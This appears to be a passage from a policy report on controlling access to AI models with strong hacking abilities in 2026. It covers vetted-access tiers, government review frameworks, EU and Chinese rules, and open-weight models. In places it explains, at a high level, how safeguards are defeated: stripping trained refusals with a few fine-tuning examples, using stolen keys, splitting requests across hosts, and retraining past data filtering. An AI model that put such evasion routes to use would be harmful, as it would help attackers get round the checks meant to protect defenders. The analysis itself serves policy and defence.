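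OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes Daybreak Blue, which gives approved users the company's general models without the filters that screen cyber requests. OpenAI recommends Blue to most defenders for work such as code review, incident response and malware analysis. Daybreak Red adds models trained specifically for security work, including GPT-5.6-Cyber. These are for finding unknown flaws, proving that exploits work and testing systems.

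Removing the filters does not remove the refusals that OpenAI trained into the model. OpenAI measured this with requests for advanced work, such as bypassing logins and chaining exploits. The ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 percent of the requests, and the same model under Blue completed 2.0 percent. The earlier GPT-5.5-Cyber, available through Red, completed 57.3 percent, and GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0 percent.

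OpenAI chose test requests far beyond most defensive work, so the tiny difference between the ordinary model and Blue does not mean that Blue is useless. The test does show how much a specialist needs Red, and that many approved specialists were still having requests refused before August.

GPT-5.6-Cyber will help with more security tasks than Sol, but it is not always better at them. It did better at turning known flaws into exploits and at judging the severity of new ones, but worse on a test of finding and reporting flaws, perhaps because its reports were shorter. A defender who mainly writes careful reports for maintainers might well prefer Blue.

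OpenAI also requires individual applicants to be at least 18 and, since September, to have a hardware security key, a small physical device for logging in. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, an organisation may have to complete a know-your-business check, the corporate version of a know-your-customer check. OpenAI then assesses the organisation's suitability, decides separately on access to Red, and confirms which users and models the approval covers.

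OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) states that by September, thousands of defenders in 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces were using Daybreak. The organisations included security companies, defence organisations and law enforcement. Glasswing had about 200 member organisations after its June expansion.

### How verified access can fail

An attacker can try to pass identity checks with someone else's documents or a shell company. Requiring a client reference and a company registration at least a year old makes this slower and more expensive, which should deter many criminals. But a state intelligence service can prepare a front company for years, and it may also employ real security specialists with genuine documents.

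*Shared and stolen accounts.* Someone the host has not verified may use a verified person's account. Defense members must now replace their API keys at least every seven days, a rule that would have cut off the ShinyHunters attacker who had the stolen key much sooner. From 15 December, they may no longer use long-lived keys. These rules help less when an intruder controls a member's computer and can use any login open on it.

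A vetted company is an attractive target because its access is worth stealing. Anthropic's limits of 75 and 25 users reduce the number of people whose mistakes could expose the stronger tiers, and its required network controls make it harder to send stolen material out. These measures cannot ensure that the company stays secure or that an approved employee never uses the tools for personal gain.

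A user can request pieces of code or information that each have ordinary uses, then combine them elsewhere into something harmful. A host may notice the pattern if one account sends all the requests over a few days. The host will probably miss it if the user spreads the requests across several hosts, which cannot see each other's logs, or runs an open-weight model on private hardware for the most suspicious part.

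There is clear public evidence of unauthorised use of ordinary accounts, but much less evidence about verified ones. No cyber misuse of the Mythos models was known up to August 2026, which is encouraging, but only a few hundred carefully chosen organisations had direct access at the time. That record is little evidence of how well the checks will work now that individuals can get Mythos with a photo ID, a paid plan and a description of their security work.

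### What defenders have found and fixed

Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, and Anthropic's scans of open-source software found another 5,500 by October. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) adds that more than 33,000 had so far been rated high or critical in severity. The partners' figures come from a survey of some members, and Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times larger.

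Finding a flaw protects users only once someone fixes it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, gives unusually detailed figures for open-source software. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had assessed 1,752 flaws that the model rated high or critical. They confirmed that 1,587 (90.6 percent) were real and that 1,094 were high or critical. By the time of the update, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 flaws of that severity to maintainers, who had patched 75.

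In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier called the data fishy because almost nothing had been patched, and objected that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it while withholding details. Part of this is innocent, because most of the reports were recent, maintainers conventionally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and publishing unfixed flaws would help attackers. His objection to the lack of independent evidence is stronger, because outsiders cannot check most of the totals until the details are public.

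Anthropic also conceded that its reports were adding to an overloaded system. Some maintainers had asked it to slow down. Commercial companies can move faster on their own code. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6.

OpenAI's open-source project pairs its models with human experts who check the findings and prepare fixes before a maintainer sees them. OpenAI's *Daybreak* page lists 1,885 findings in 65 projects and 661 patches, of which maintainers had accepted 458, or about seven in ten. This acceptance rate suggests that sending a tested fix with the report helps a lot. The figures do not include how many users have installed the repaired versions.

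Defenders could get some of this benefit without restricted models. Companies using Anthropic's security scanner with Opus 4.7, a model Anthropic also sold to ordinary customers, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. The better argument for letting defenders use Mythos is that it can find and exploit subtler flaws. Measuring the benefit of special access would require giving some teams restricted models and similar teams public ones for the same period, then comparing how many serious flaws each group repaired.

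On 8 October, Anthropic (2026) admitted that it had not yet achieved "a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". Experts quoted a day earlier in Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* also saw fixing bugs as the bottleneck.

### Small firms, independent researchers and foreign defenders

Verification arguably favours organisations that already have certificates, lawyers and security departments. Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Daybreak's 2,000 organisations and workspaces are a small fraction of that number.

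Small testing firms can use the same alternative route that the Leeds firm could use, but a sole trader with no accreditation or published finding would fail the two-tester rule. Independent researchers can get Defense Access but not Red Team Access, so they can confirm a flaw but may be blocked when they try to develop the full exploit. This restriction is hard on people who find flaws for rewards, because software companies often want convincing proof before they pay.

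Automated checks also produce errors that individuals struggle to correct. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a user reports passing the outside identity check but still being told the account was ineligible. Support staff reportedly could not find the reason or escalate the case. The same user got into Anthropic's programme immediately. One complaint is not enough to establish how common such errors are. A large company with the same problem would usually have a sales contact to call.

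Both companies offer credits. OpenAI has committed $1 billion in subsidised access, training and technical help over about six months, with priority for defenders such as water utilities, local governments, community banks and open-source maintainers. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks* notes that this is not cash. This matters because credits pay for finding flaws, and a small utility may have nobody free to install the fixes. The training and technical help could therefore be more useful to it than the credits.

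Anthropic offers open-source projects free scans, and its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced $35 million in credits for organisations securing open-source software. It also described a way for people to benefit from Mythos without being able to instruct it. A company connects its code to a scanner, Mythos examines the code in the background, and the company receives a list of flaws and suggested patches.

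A service that doesn't let customers write their own instructions is the best option for a small business that only wants its software checked. It avoids most of the vetting, because customers have little opportunity to ask for an attack. It is much less helpful to an incident responder, who has to keep asking new questions as an intrusion unfolds.

Foreign defenders have some access. The June group of Glasswing members covered more than 15 countries, and Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* cites a Financial Times list that includes France, India, Japan and South Korea. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites the same newspaper's report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had received access. *'Ukraine is already on the front line'* (Stan,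 2026) reports that OpenAI opened Daybreak to Ukraine in September to protect civilian infrastructure. Ukraine's national response team had handled nearly 6,000 incidents in 2025.

These are mostly countries friendly to the United States, and a defender elsewhere may fail verification for reasons unrelated to its own conduct. According to an earlier October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* page, the company considers a country's legal environment and the risk that someone could force a member to hand over its access. This concern is sensible where a security service can order a private firm to cooperate. But a hospital in such a country runs much of the same software as a hospital in Leeds, and it has to wait for others to find and fix the flaws.

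## Making access controls mandatory: who decides who may use a model

Anthropic and OpenAI chose to verify the users of their strongest cyber tools, and either company could stop at any time. A law could require them to continue. In 2026 the US government mostly used measures between voluntary action and law, such as requests and signed promises, so it is often hard to tell how voluntary a measure was.

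### From a company's choice to a legal duty

One test of how voluntary a measure is would be what a company risks by declining it. If Anthropic closed its verification programme, it would lose some customers and goodwill, but no official could punish it. A company that breaks a public promise to the government risks embarrassment and perhaps stricter rules later. A company under government pressure has no legal duty to comply either, but it knows that officials could use other powers against it. A company that breaches a legal duty risks a fine, a prosecution or a ban.

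A measure can bind a company tightly without restricting who may use its models, because people often confuse three different duties:

- A testing duty requires someone to examine a model before release, much like a crash test for cars. A model that fails stays off the market, and a model that passes may go to anyone.
- A customer-check duty requires the host to find out who its customers are, as a bank does when it opens an account. It excludes only people who cannot or will not identify themselves.
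- A refusal duty requires the host to deny service to particular people or for particular uses, as sanctions law does.

A duty to refuse certain users is the only duty that directly determines who may use a model, but it works badly without customer checks. Commerce's June order required Anthropic to refuse foreigners, whom it could not identify, so the company blocked everyone.

### The order of 2 June and its unpublished framework

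The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June, set up a voluntary review. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their cyber capabilities. A developer can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", and can work with officials to select those partners for early access. Press reports usually say, incorrectly, that the 30 days come before public release. The order also rules out using its section on the review to create a mandatory licence or permit for new models.

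On 21 May, Trump had declined to sign an earlier version. PBS quotes him as saying he did not want to get in the way of the American lead over China, and reports that some in the industry had expected a review period longer than 30 days.

Officials finished the detailed framework by 1 August and went through it with selected companies on 4 August, but did not publish it. According to Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. Officials from several agencies review the model. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed access logs, and the developer limits its own employees' use of it.

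The framework restricts some use inside the company during the review and gives officials a say in who the first outside users are. Neither restriction applies to a developer that does not participate. Once a reviewed model is released, no known provision of the framework limits who may buy access.

### The government-approved customers of GPT-5.6 Sol

On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol and two smaller models to about 20 companies. The framework did not exist yet, and the order against Anthropic was two weeks old. According to The Next Web (2026), the release was the first time an American company had launched a frontier model under a government-managed access list.

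Accounts differ on how much control the government had. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government had approved the companies' participation. OpenAI wrote only that it had "shared" their participation with the government, and that officials had asked for the limited preview. The difference matters because a government that is only told which companies are taking part cannot exclude any of them.

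When the restrictions ended, a White House official denied that OpenAI had needed clearance, saying "No such permission is required or granted" (Axios, *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026). That accurately describes the June order, but OpenAI almost certainly knew what had happened when Anthropic did not withdraw its models voluntarily, so "pressure" describes its situation better than "choice". OpenAI may also have had its own reasons to go slowly, since Fortune (2026) reports that it had planned two more weeks of human testing before the full launch.

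The preview restricted access more than any other American measure discussed here except the order against Anthropic. For 13 days, until the general release on 9 July, only those on the list could use the models. OpenAI's own tests only moderately supported this restriction. Sol found the beginnings of an exploit in Firefox and Chrome but did not produce a working one, and it stayed below the company's "Cyber Critical" threshold. The government may have had more worrying results from its classified tests, but it has not published any.

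OpenAI objected to making government approval of customers a lasting practice. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that same month for binding tests before release. According to a headline in Constellation Research's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 in limited preview pending US goverment sign off*, he wants governments to have the power to block "dangerous" AI systems.

A person could hold both positions, because Amodei's proposal has officials judge models, while OpenAI objects to officials judging its customers. There are only a few frontier models each year, and a test can apply the same standard to all of them. There are far more customers. By September, OpenAI's Daybreak programme alone had about a hundred times as many members as the Sol preview.

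The best argument for making tests binding is that the developer with the most to hide can most easily skip a voluntary test, so only careful competitors are delayed. A statute could also set the standard in advance, which the June order against Anthropic did not do. The weak point of such a statute, as with export lists, is the threshold. Without an agreed score above which a model is too dangerous to release, officials with the power to block releases would have much the same discretion they had in June.

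### The September accord and proposals for binding review

Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's new name for AI) on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The controls should monitor cyber risks and stop models from hacking systems in unintended ways, so they address unintended actions by AI agents at least as much as misuse.

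On 3 December the companies agreed on dates. By 31 December each must form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each must have minimum internal standards in place and will aim to hold a board committee meeting. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

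Trump called the accord "morally binding", while Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The accord does not restrict who may use a model, so a company could meet every deadline and still sell its strongest model to anyone who can pay.

Also on 29 September, opponents in the Senate blocked a bill that would have made reviews mandatory. Pressure for such a law had been growing. Two weeks earlier, the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation and many other groups had sent Senate leaders a letter asking for safety standards set by the government and compulsory, independent audits (ARI, 2026).

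Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, proposed something close to this on 7 October. Under her plan, the federal standards institute NIST would write measurable standards for catastrophic risks, including AI-enabled cyberattacks, with specialised standards for open-source models. Developers should not release a covered model until an independent audit confirms that it meets the standards, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026).

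Cantwell's framework is a statement of principles and is not yet binding. If Congress enacted it, nobody outside the developer could use a model before it was audited, but the audit requirement would not limit who could use it afterwards. A criminal with a stolen API key could still use a model whose safeguards had passed the audit.

People also disagree about whether the federal government or the states should decide. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* that a federal framework would help only if it replaced state laws, because differing state rules are costly and confusing. The coalition behind the September letter wants a federal minimum that states may exceed. Londono has a good point about a testing duty, since a developer cannot sensibly release one model in Ohio and another in Oregon. State rules on who must pay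 after an attack would cause much less duplication.

### Cloud customers, the EU and China

The clearest American attempt at a general duty to check customers came from President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) and an older order on foreign cyberattacks. In January 2024 BIS proposed requiring American companies that rent out computing power to verify the identity of their foreign customers and to report those who trained large models with potential for malicious cyber activity. Commerce could also have barred or limited accounts for particular foreign persons or places, which would have required companies to refuse some customers.

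BIS had not finished the rule when Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025. The identity checks had a separate basis in the older order, which Trump had signed at the end of his first term. The proposal would have helped against an attacker who rents servers under a false name to run an open-weight model. It would probably not have covered someone who only sends questions to a hosted model, because it concerned services on which customers run software they choose themselves.

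The European Union's AI Act has legal penalties but gives developers a good deal of freedom. It presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, test the model (including by simulated attack), reduce the risks, secure the model against theft and report serious incidents. The developer does not need the Commission's approval to release the model. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, and to restrict or withdraw a model.

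The Act does not specify which customers developers may serve. Its voluntary code of practice mentions limiting access to vetted users as one possible safeguard, so a developer might adopt tiered access to meet its duty to reduce risk, but it could leave access open if it found another adequate safeguard.

China requires more before release. A company offering a generative AI service that could influence public opinion must assess its security and file with the authorities before opening it to the public in mainland China. In practice the filing works much like a licence, though the filing rules do not cover services offered only abroad. The assessment focuses much more on the content of answers, such as banned political material, than on hacking. The 2023 rules also impose a refusal duty, but only once a provider discovers illegal use. The provider must then act against the user, for example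 by restricting or ending the service, and report the case.

| Measure | What a company risks by declining | Effect on who may use a model |
|---|---|---|
| Order of 2 June and its framework | No stated penalty | Officials help to choose early partners if the developer takes part |
| GPT-5.6 Sol preview | Possible use of other government powers | About 20 companies for 13 days |
| Accord of 29 September | Embarrassment | None |
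| Blocked Senate bill | Nothing, as it did not become law | None |
| Cantwell's framework | Nothing until Congress acts | No release before an audit |
| 2024 cloud proposal | Penalties, if BIS had adopted it | Exclusion of unverified foreign customers and those Commerce named |
| EU AI Act | Fines, restriction or withdrawal | None directly |
| China's filing system | Loss of the right to offer the service | Removal of users caught breaking the law |

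The Sol preview restricted access the most, though it was not based on any statute. The EU enforces its law with fines, but that law lets developers choose their customers. The number of mandatory AI laws is therefore a poor measure of how hard it is to obtain a model.

### Government, developer or accredited third party

If a law required hosts to limit their strongest cyber capabilities to approved users, someone would have to approve those users. The choice of approver would matter a lot to applicants such as the security team of a hospital in Porto, a lone researcher in Ohio who studies home routers, and a Virginia contractor that defends water utilities and employs several engineers from India.

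A government can check applicants against intelligence about front companies, which no host can do. But American officials know little about a hospital in Porto and would need Portugal's help. Axios could not establish whether even foreign governments would count as trusted partners under the August framework. The researcher would also struggle to get access, because the Sol preview and the June exemption for Mythos 5 both went to organisations. The contractor would have the best chance because officials already know who protects American water systems, but the Indian engineers would need an exemption under an order like the one in June.

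Developers already have a working system of tiered access. Anthropic's could admit all three applicants if no export order applied, but it would keep the researcher out of the tier for developing full exploits. Developers can also monitor users after approval and respond within minutes.

A developer has a commercial reason to be generous with access for a large contractor and strict with a researcher, who brings in almost no money and could still embarrass it badly. The developer can also refuse access without giving reasons, and the applicant must then start again at every other host.

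An accredited third party could check an applicant once and issue a credential that every host accepts. This would help the researcher most, because a professional body could judge a record of responsibly reported flaws much better than an automated form can. A Portuguese body could vouch for the hospital in its own language. The contractor would gain less, though it could avoid sending its employees' documents to several hosts.

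No such body exists for AI access. The outside auditors in the September accord would not fill that role, because they would check the developers' controls, not the developers' customers. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warns that even for testing models, a system of certified assessors does not exist and would take years to build. A credential accepted everywhere would also be more valuable to steal, and assessors who depend on applicants' fees may become lenient.

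Dividing the work among several parties would serve these applicants better than leaving it all to one. The law would set published criteria and a right of appeal, and the government would list the people whom hosts must refuse. Accredited bodies would verify the other applicants, and hosts would monitor use and suspend suspicious accounts. Developers will have to verify applicants until the accredited bodies exist, which is a good reason to let applicants appeal developers' decisions now.

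### Objections to mandatory control

Officials who approve customers can reward friends. The administration's bad relations with Anthropic and the lack of published criteria for the Sol list make this a practical concern. The June order also states that it creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a company left off a list could not sue on the basis of the order alone. Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

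Favouritism would remain if developers chose who gets access, because they have customers and partners to please. Published criteria and written reasons would reduce it, whoever decides. A White House official defended keeping the framework private by saying that officials do not have to broadcast everything that is unclassified (Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). This is a weak defence, because secrecy makes sense for the test questions, which developers could train models on, but not for the definition of a covered model. In August the nonprofit Protect Democracy (2026) requested the framework's text, its legal basis and the participants' names, and later sued to get them, according to IAPP.

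A government site holding several companies' unreleased models would be an obvious target for foreign spies, and giving more people early access increases the risk of leaks. The June order calls for protections against insiders and cyberattacks, and the framework's access logs would help to trace a theft. The risk falls further if evaluators test a model on the developer's own servers, because they never hold the weights. Tests that require retraining the model may need deeper access, so the risk of leaks is a stronger objection to them.

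How much harm a delay does depends on what else happens during the review. Open-weight models such as GLM-5.3 are about four months behind the American frontier, so a 30-day wait could use up a quarter of defenders' head start over anyone who downloads such a model. The wait does much less harm if the developer is still testing anyway, as OpenAI was in June. However, Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that officials want models as close to launch as possible, which leaves less of the developer's own work to overlap with the review. A fixed deadline, with release allowed if officials miss it, would at least stop a slow agency from blocking a model by doing nothing.

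Customer checks intrude on users' privacy in a way that testing does not. Even a rule aimed only at foreigners makes a host question every customer. A duty to refuse forbidden uses intrudes further, because the host has to read or scan requests to find them. People with good reasons for anonymity, such as a researcher investigating a government's spyware, would suffer most. The law could limit this by requiring checks only for the strongest cyber tools, and an accredited body could issue a credential confirming that a user is approved without passing on their passport. But someone would still have to keep a record of who holds each credential, or the police could not trace an attack.

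Large companies may gain from this. The White House previewed its framework to a selected group, which Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* largely left out smaller and open-source developers. More than 25 organisations asked the administration to publish the framework. Some open-source developers told Nolan that customers might prefer "government-approved" closed models, and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute called the process a "de facto licensing regime".

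Excluding open models has drawbacks for their developers, but it also lets them avoid the review and its delays. A threshold based on capability would spare most small companies the review too, as few of them train models near the frontier. The advantage some companies gain from having read the rules is harder to justify. A start-up planning next year's model cannot tell whether the framework would cover it, while its largest competitors can ask the officials who wrote the framework.

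## Models with downloadable weights: what each instrument can still reach

Customer checks, access tiers and refusal duties all need a host to apply them, and there is no host when someone runs downloaded weights on their own machine.

### What changes at publication

Suppose a developer releases a model's weights and then learns that a gang is using the model to break into hospitals. With a hosted model, the developer could close the gang's accounts, tighten its filters and give its logs to the police. With an open-weight model, the developer can take down its own download page and release a safer version, but the gang still has the old one. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that nobody can roll back all existing copies or ensure they all receive safety updates. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) adds that a fix works only if the people using the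 model choose to adopt it, which a gang has no reason to do.

The developer has no user logs. A download site may record that someone fetched a file, but not what they do with it or how many people they pass it to. Within days there will be copies in many countries, and no single court will be able to reach most of them.

Filters and monitoring run on a host's servers, so they do not come with the download. Trained refusals do, but they are easy to remove. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which Qi and colleagues broke down the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten training examples for less than 20 cents. Their attack also worked on Llama-2, an open-weight model. Even without tampering, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability.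 On safety, it didn’t*.

### Five places where law can still act

Before release, the developer normally holds the only copies, so a legislature can require it to test the model, delay publication, or not publish at all. American export law is less useful at this stage, because it can cover sending unpublished weights to a partner in Shanghai but exempts publication, as the former Diffusion Rule did. Requiring a licence to publish would also raise the free-speech problem from the Bernstein case. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech but recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system.

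The download site Hugging Face alone had more than two million public models by 2025. A court could order such a site to remove a model, which would stop many casual downloads. A determined attacker would look for a copy elsewhere, so removal helps most in the first few hours, before copies spread.

*Cloud hosts.* Companies that run open-weight models as a paid service can check and monitor their customers much as Anthropic does. A company that only rents out machines usually can't see which model a customer is running.

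*Computing power.* The largest open-weight models need a lot of hardware. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* gives the size of Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, as 2.8 trillion parameters. Compressed to half a byte per parameter, the weights take up

2.8 × 10^12 × 0.5 = 1.4 × 10^12 bytes, or 1,400 gigabytes.

An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would fill 18 chips. Few criminals own that much equipment, and one who rents it has to deal with a cloud company again. Smaller models avoid this problem. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page listing the research group's studies, models that fit on consumer graphics cards match frontier performance within a year.

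Hacking is a crime whichever model the attacker uses. But when the attacker runs a private copy, the police cannot ask a host for the prompts, so they have to find the attacker through other traces.

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after developers lose control of published weights, "but only at the right chokepoints". A chokepoint is a stage that is hard to avoid and that a government can block. By this test, chips are the best target, because they are physical goods from a few manufacturers and already need licences for some destinations. Unpublished weights also qualify while few people have them. Rented computing partly qualifies, through the November BIS rule on chips for foreign data centres. Download sites do not qualify, and neither do lone attackers, because they need nothing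 that an exporter has to ship.

| Where law acts | Export control | Access control | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | Private transfers of unpublished weights | Testing or a waiting period, if a law requires it | Careless release |
| Download site | Almost nothing once weights are public | Removal, or identity checks for new downloads | Ignoring a removal order |
| Cloud host | Its supply of advanced chips | Customer checks, monitoring and suspension | Ignoring visible misuse |
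| Computing power | Chip licences | Identity checks on large rentals | Knowingly supplying an attacker |
| The misuser | Dealings with named end users | Nothing on private hardware | Full, if the victim can find them and they can pay |

### How far open models lag in hacking

*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, Epoch AI, 16 October 2026) estimates how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in hacking. It uses the Cyber ECI, the cybersecurity version of an index that combines a model's results on different tests into one score. GLM-5.3 had the highest score of any open-weight model, and the best closed models had reached that level six to seven months earlier.

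Other estimates are similar. In July, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Lyptus Research estimated 5.7 months, according to The Decoder. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found a shorter average lag for general ability.

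Public benchmarks may make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public benchmarks with private ones and concludes that the public ones understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. The post also notes that private tests may overstate the gap, because testers often run open models through outside hosts whose faulty set-ups can lower the scores.

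A lag in months is also a poor measure of the difference in danger, which depends on how much the closed models improved in that time. In July, British and American evaluators tested Kimi K3 on a cyber range, a simulated company network that the model has to break into step by step. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. The evaluators concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems if someone directed it and gave it initial access. On ExploitBench, it achieved the most severe outcome, running code of its choice on the target, in none of 41 tasks. The best closed models did so in an average of 20 tasks with their safeguards off, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

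Moonshot's next model did much better. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, covers three new ranges with stronger defences. Neither model completed the hardest one. Mythos 5 came out in June and Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November, a gap of about five months, and AISI judges that the gap has broadly held. But since November, anyone has been able to download a model that performs about as well on these ranges as Mythos 5, which Commerce put under an export order in June. Each successful attack cost about $42 to run, according to Martin's *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (2026).

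### What Moonshot gained by removing training data

Moonshot tried to make Kimi K3.1 Pro less useful to attackers by removing cyberattack material from its training. The Next Web reported in October that this cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 percent to 81 percent. The model's predecessor had scored 33 percent.

The removal doubled the failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 percent. But without it the new model would have improved on the old one by 57.5 points, and the removal reduced that gain by only 9.5 points, about a sixth. Most of the gain in hacking skill must therefore have come from material that Moonshot kept, probably ordinary code and training in long programming tasks, which a developer can't remove without ruining the product.

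Removing data also does not teach a model to refuse. Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of AISI's hacking tasks, and the testers did not have to modify or trick it.

A user can reverse data removal by training the model on attack material, much of which is public. This takes more work than stripping out refusals because the model has to learn something new, but a model that already scores 81 percent has little left to learn. Data removal probably works better against dangers that depend on a few specialised facts, such as a recipe for a toxin, than against hacking, a skill closely tied to programming.

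Moonshot's figures come from one test, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) treats the effectiveness of safeguards for open-weight models as unsettled. A good experiment would give several teams the filtered model and a fixed retraining budget, then measure how quickly they restored the score to 90.5 percent. Data removal is still worth doing because it is one of the few safeguards that stay with the weights, but a law should not treat it as proof that a model is safe to publish.

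### When restricting one model helps

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes marginal risk as the extent to which releasing a model increases the risk to society beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. Opponents of restrictions often use this idea, because keeping one model from the public does little good if a similar one is a click away. For a restriction to help, three premises have to be true:

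1. Attackers lack a close substitute.
2. The delay is useful.
3. Defenders lose less than attackers.

In June 2026, no open-weight model could replace Mythos 5 for an attacker who needed its best abilities, though many could help an attacker find leaked passwords. Uren (2026) was therefore premature in arguing that month that advances in open-weight models had made the debate over Mythos moot. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for hacking at its release but still significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models, and the July results for Kimi K3 showed a similar gap. By December, the claim that Mythos 5 had no open substitute was much weaker.

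Judging each release against the latest open model also lets small increases in risk accumulate. Suppose a regulator allows any release that raises attackers' success rate by no more than two percentage points. Ten releases in a row could each pass and together raise the rate from 30 to 50 percent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise warns that small increases can add up. The regulator would detect the total increase by comparing each release with a fixed baseline, such as the success rate at the start of the year.

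**Delay.** A delay of a few months helps if defenders use the time. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a fix is public before users receive it. Firefox's developers publish security fixes in the source code before the update ships. GLM-5.3 worked out the flaws from these fixes and built working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. If a user visited a malicious website, the attacker could take files from their computer.

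Holding back GLM-5.3 would have given Firefox's developers time to shorten the gap between publishing fixes and shipping them. If they had kept the old schedule, the same gap would have opened with every later release, and the delay would have achieved very little. The benefit is simpler for old flaws, because each one repaired during the delay is permanently removed from the machines that install the fix.

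Lambert (2026) revisits his earlier claim in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that the world would have been more or less fine if the weights of Claude Mythos had leaked in April. He had reasoned that GLM-5.3 later reached Mythos's level of capability and little public evidence of change followed. By 30 October, after a wave of critical flaws that people called "Black October", he still largely held this view but was nervous about it. He rightly points out that an exploit is only one step in an attack, since someone still has to get victims to visit the website carrying it.

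But GLM-5.3's weights came out months after April, and defenders had been using Mythos to repair software in the meantime. The calm that Lambert observed may be partly due to that delay, so it is weak evidence about what a leak in April would have done.

How a restriction affects defenders and attackers depends mostly on its timing. If a government stops a model before release, neither side gets the weights, and vetted defenders can still use hosted models. If it bans a model that is already public, companies obey but criminals keep their copies, so the ban takes access almost entirely from defenders. Even an early restriction hurts a hospital that can't send confidential data to an outside host, or a researcher who fails verification. *中国开放权重与美国AI产业* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu, notes that Chinese models can do defensive tasks that closed American models won't.

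The argument therefore supports a limited delay in releasing an open-weight model that would be clearly better at hacking than any already public, but it gives almost no support to banning a model that people have been downloading for months.

### The dispute over Chinese open models

In July 2026 the White House was considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models such as Kimi K3. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on answers from Claude Fable 5 and of having access to export-controlled Nvidia chips, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. By 27 July the Chinese state newspaper China Daily had covered the possible sanctions in *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026).

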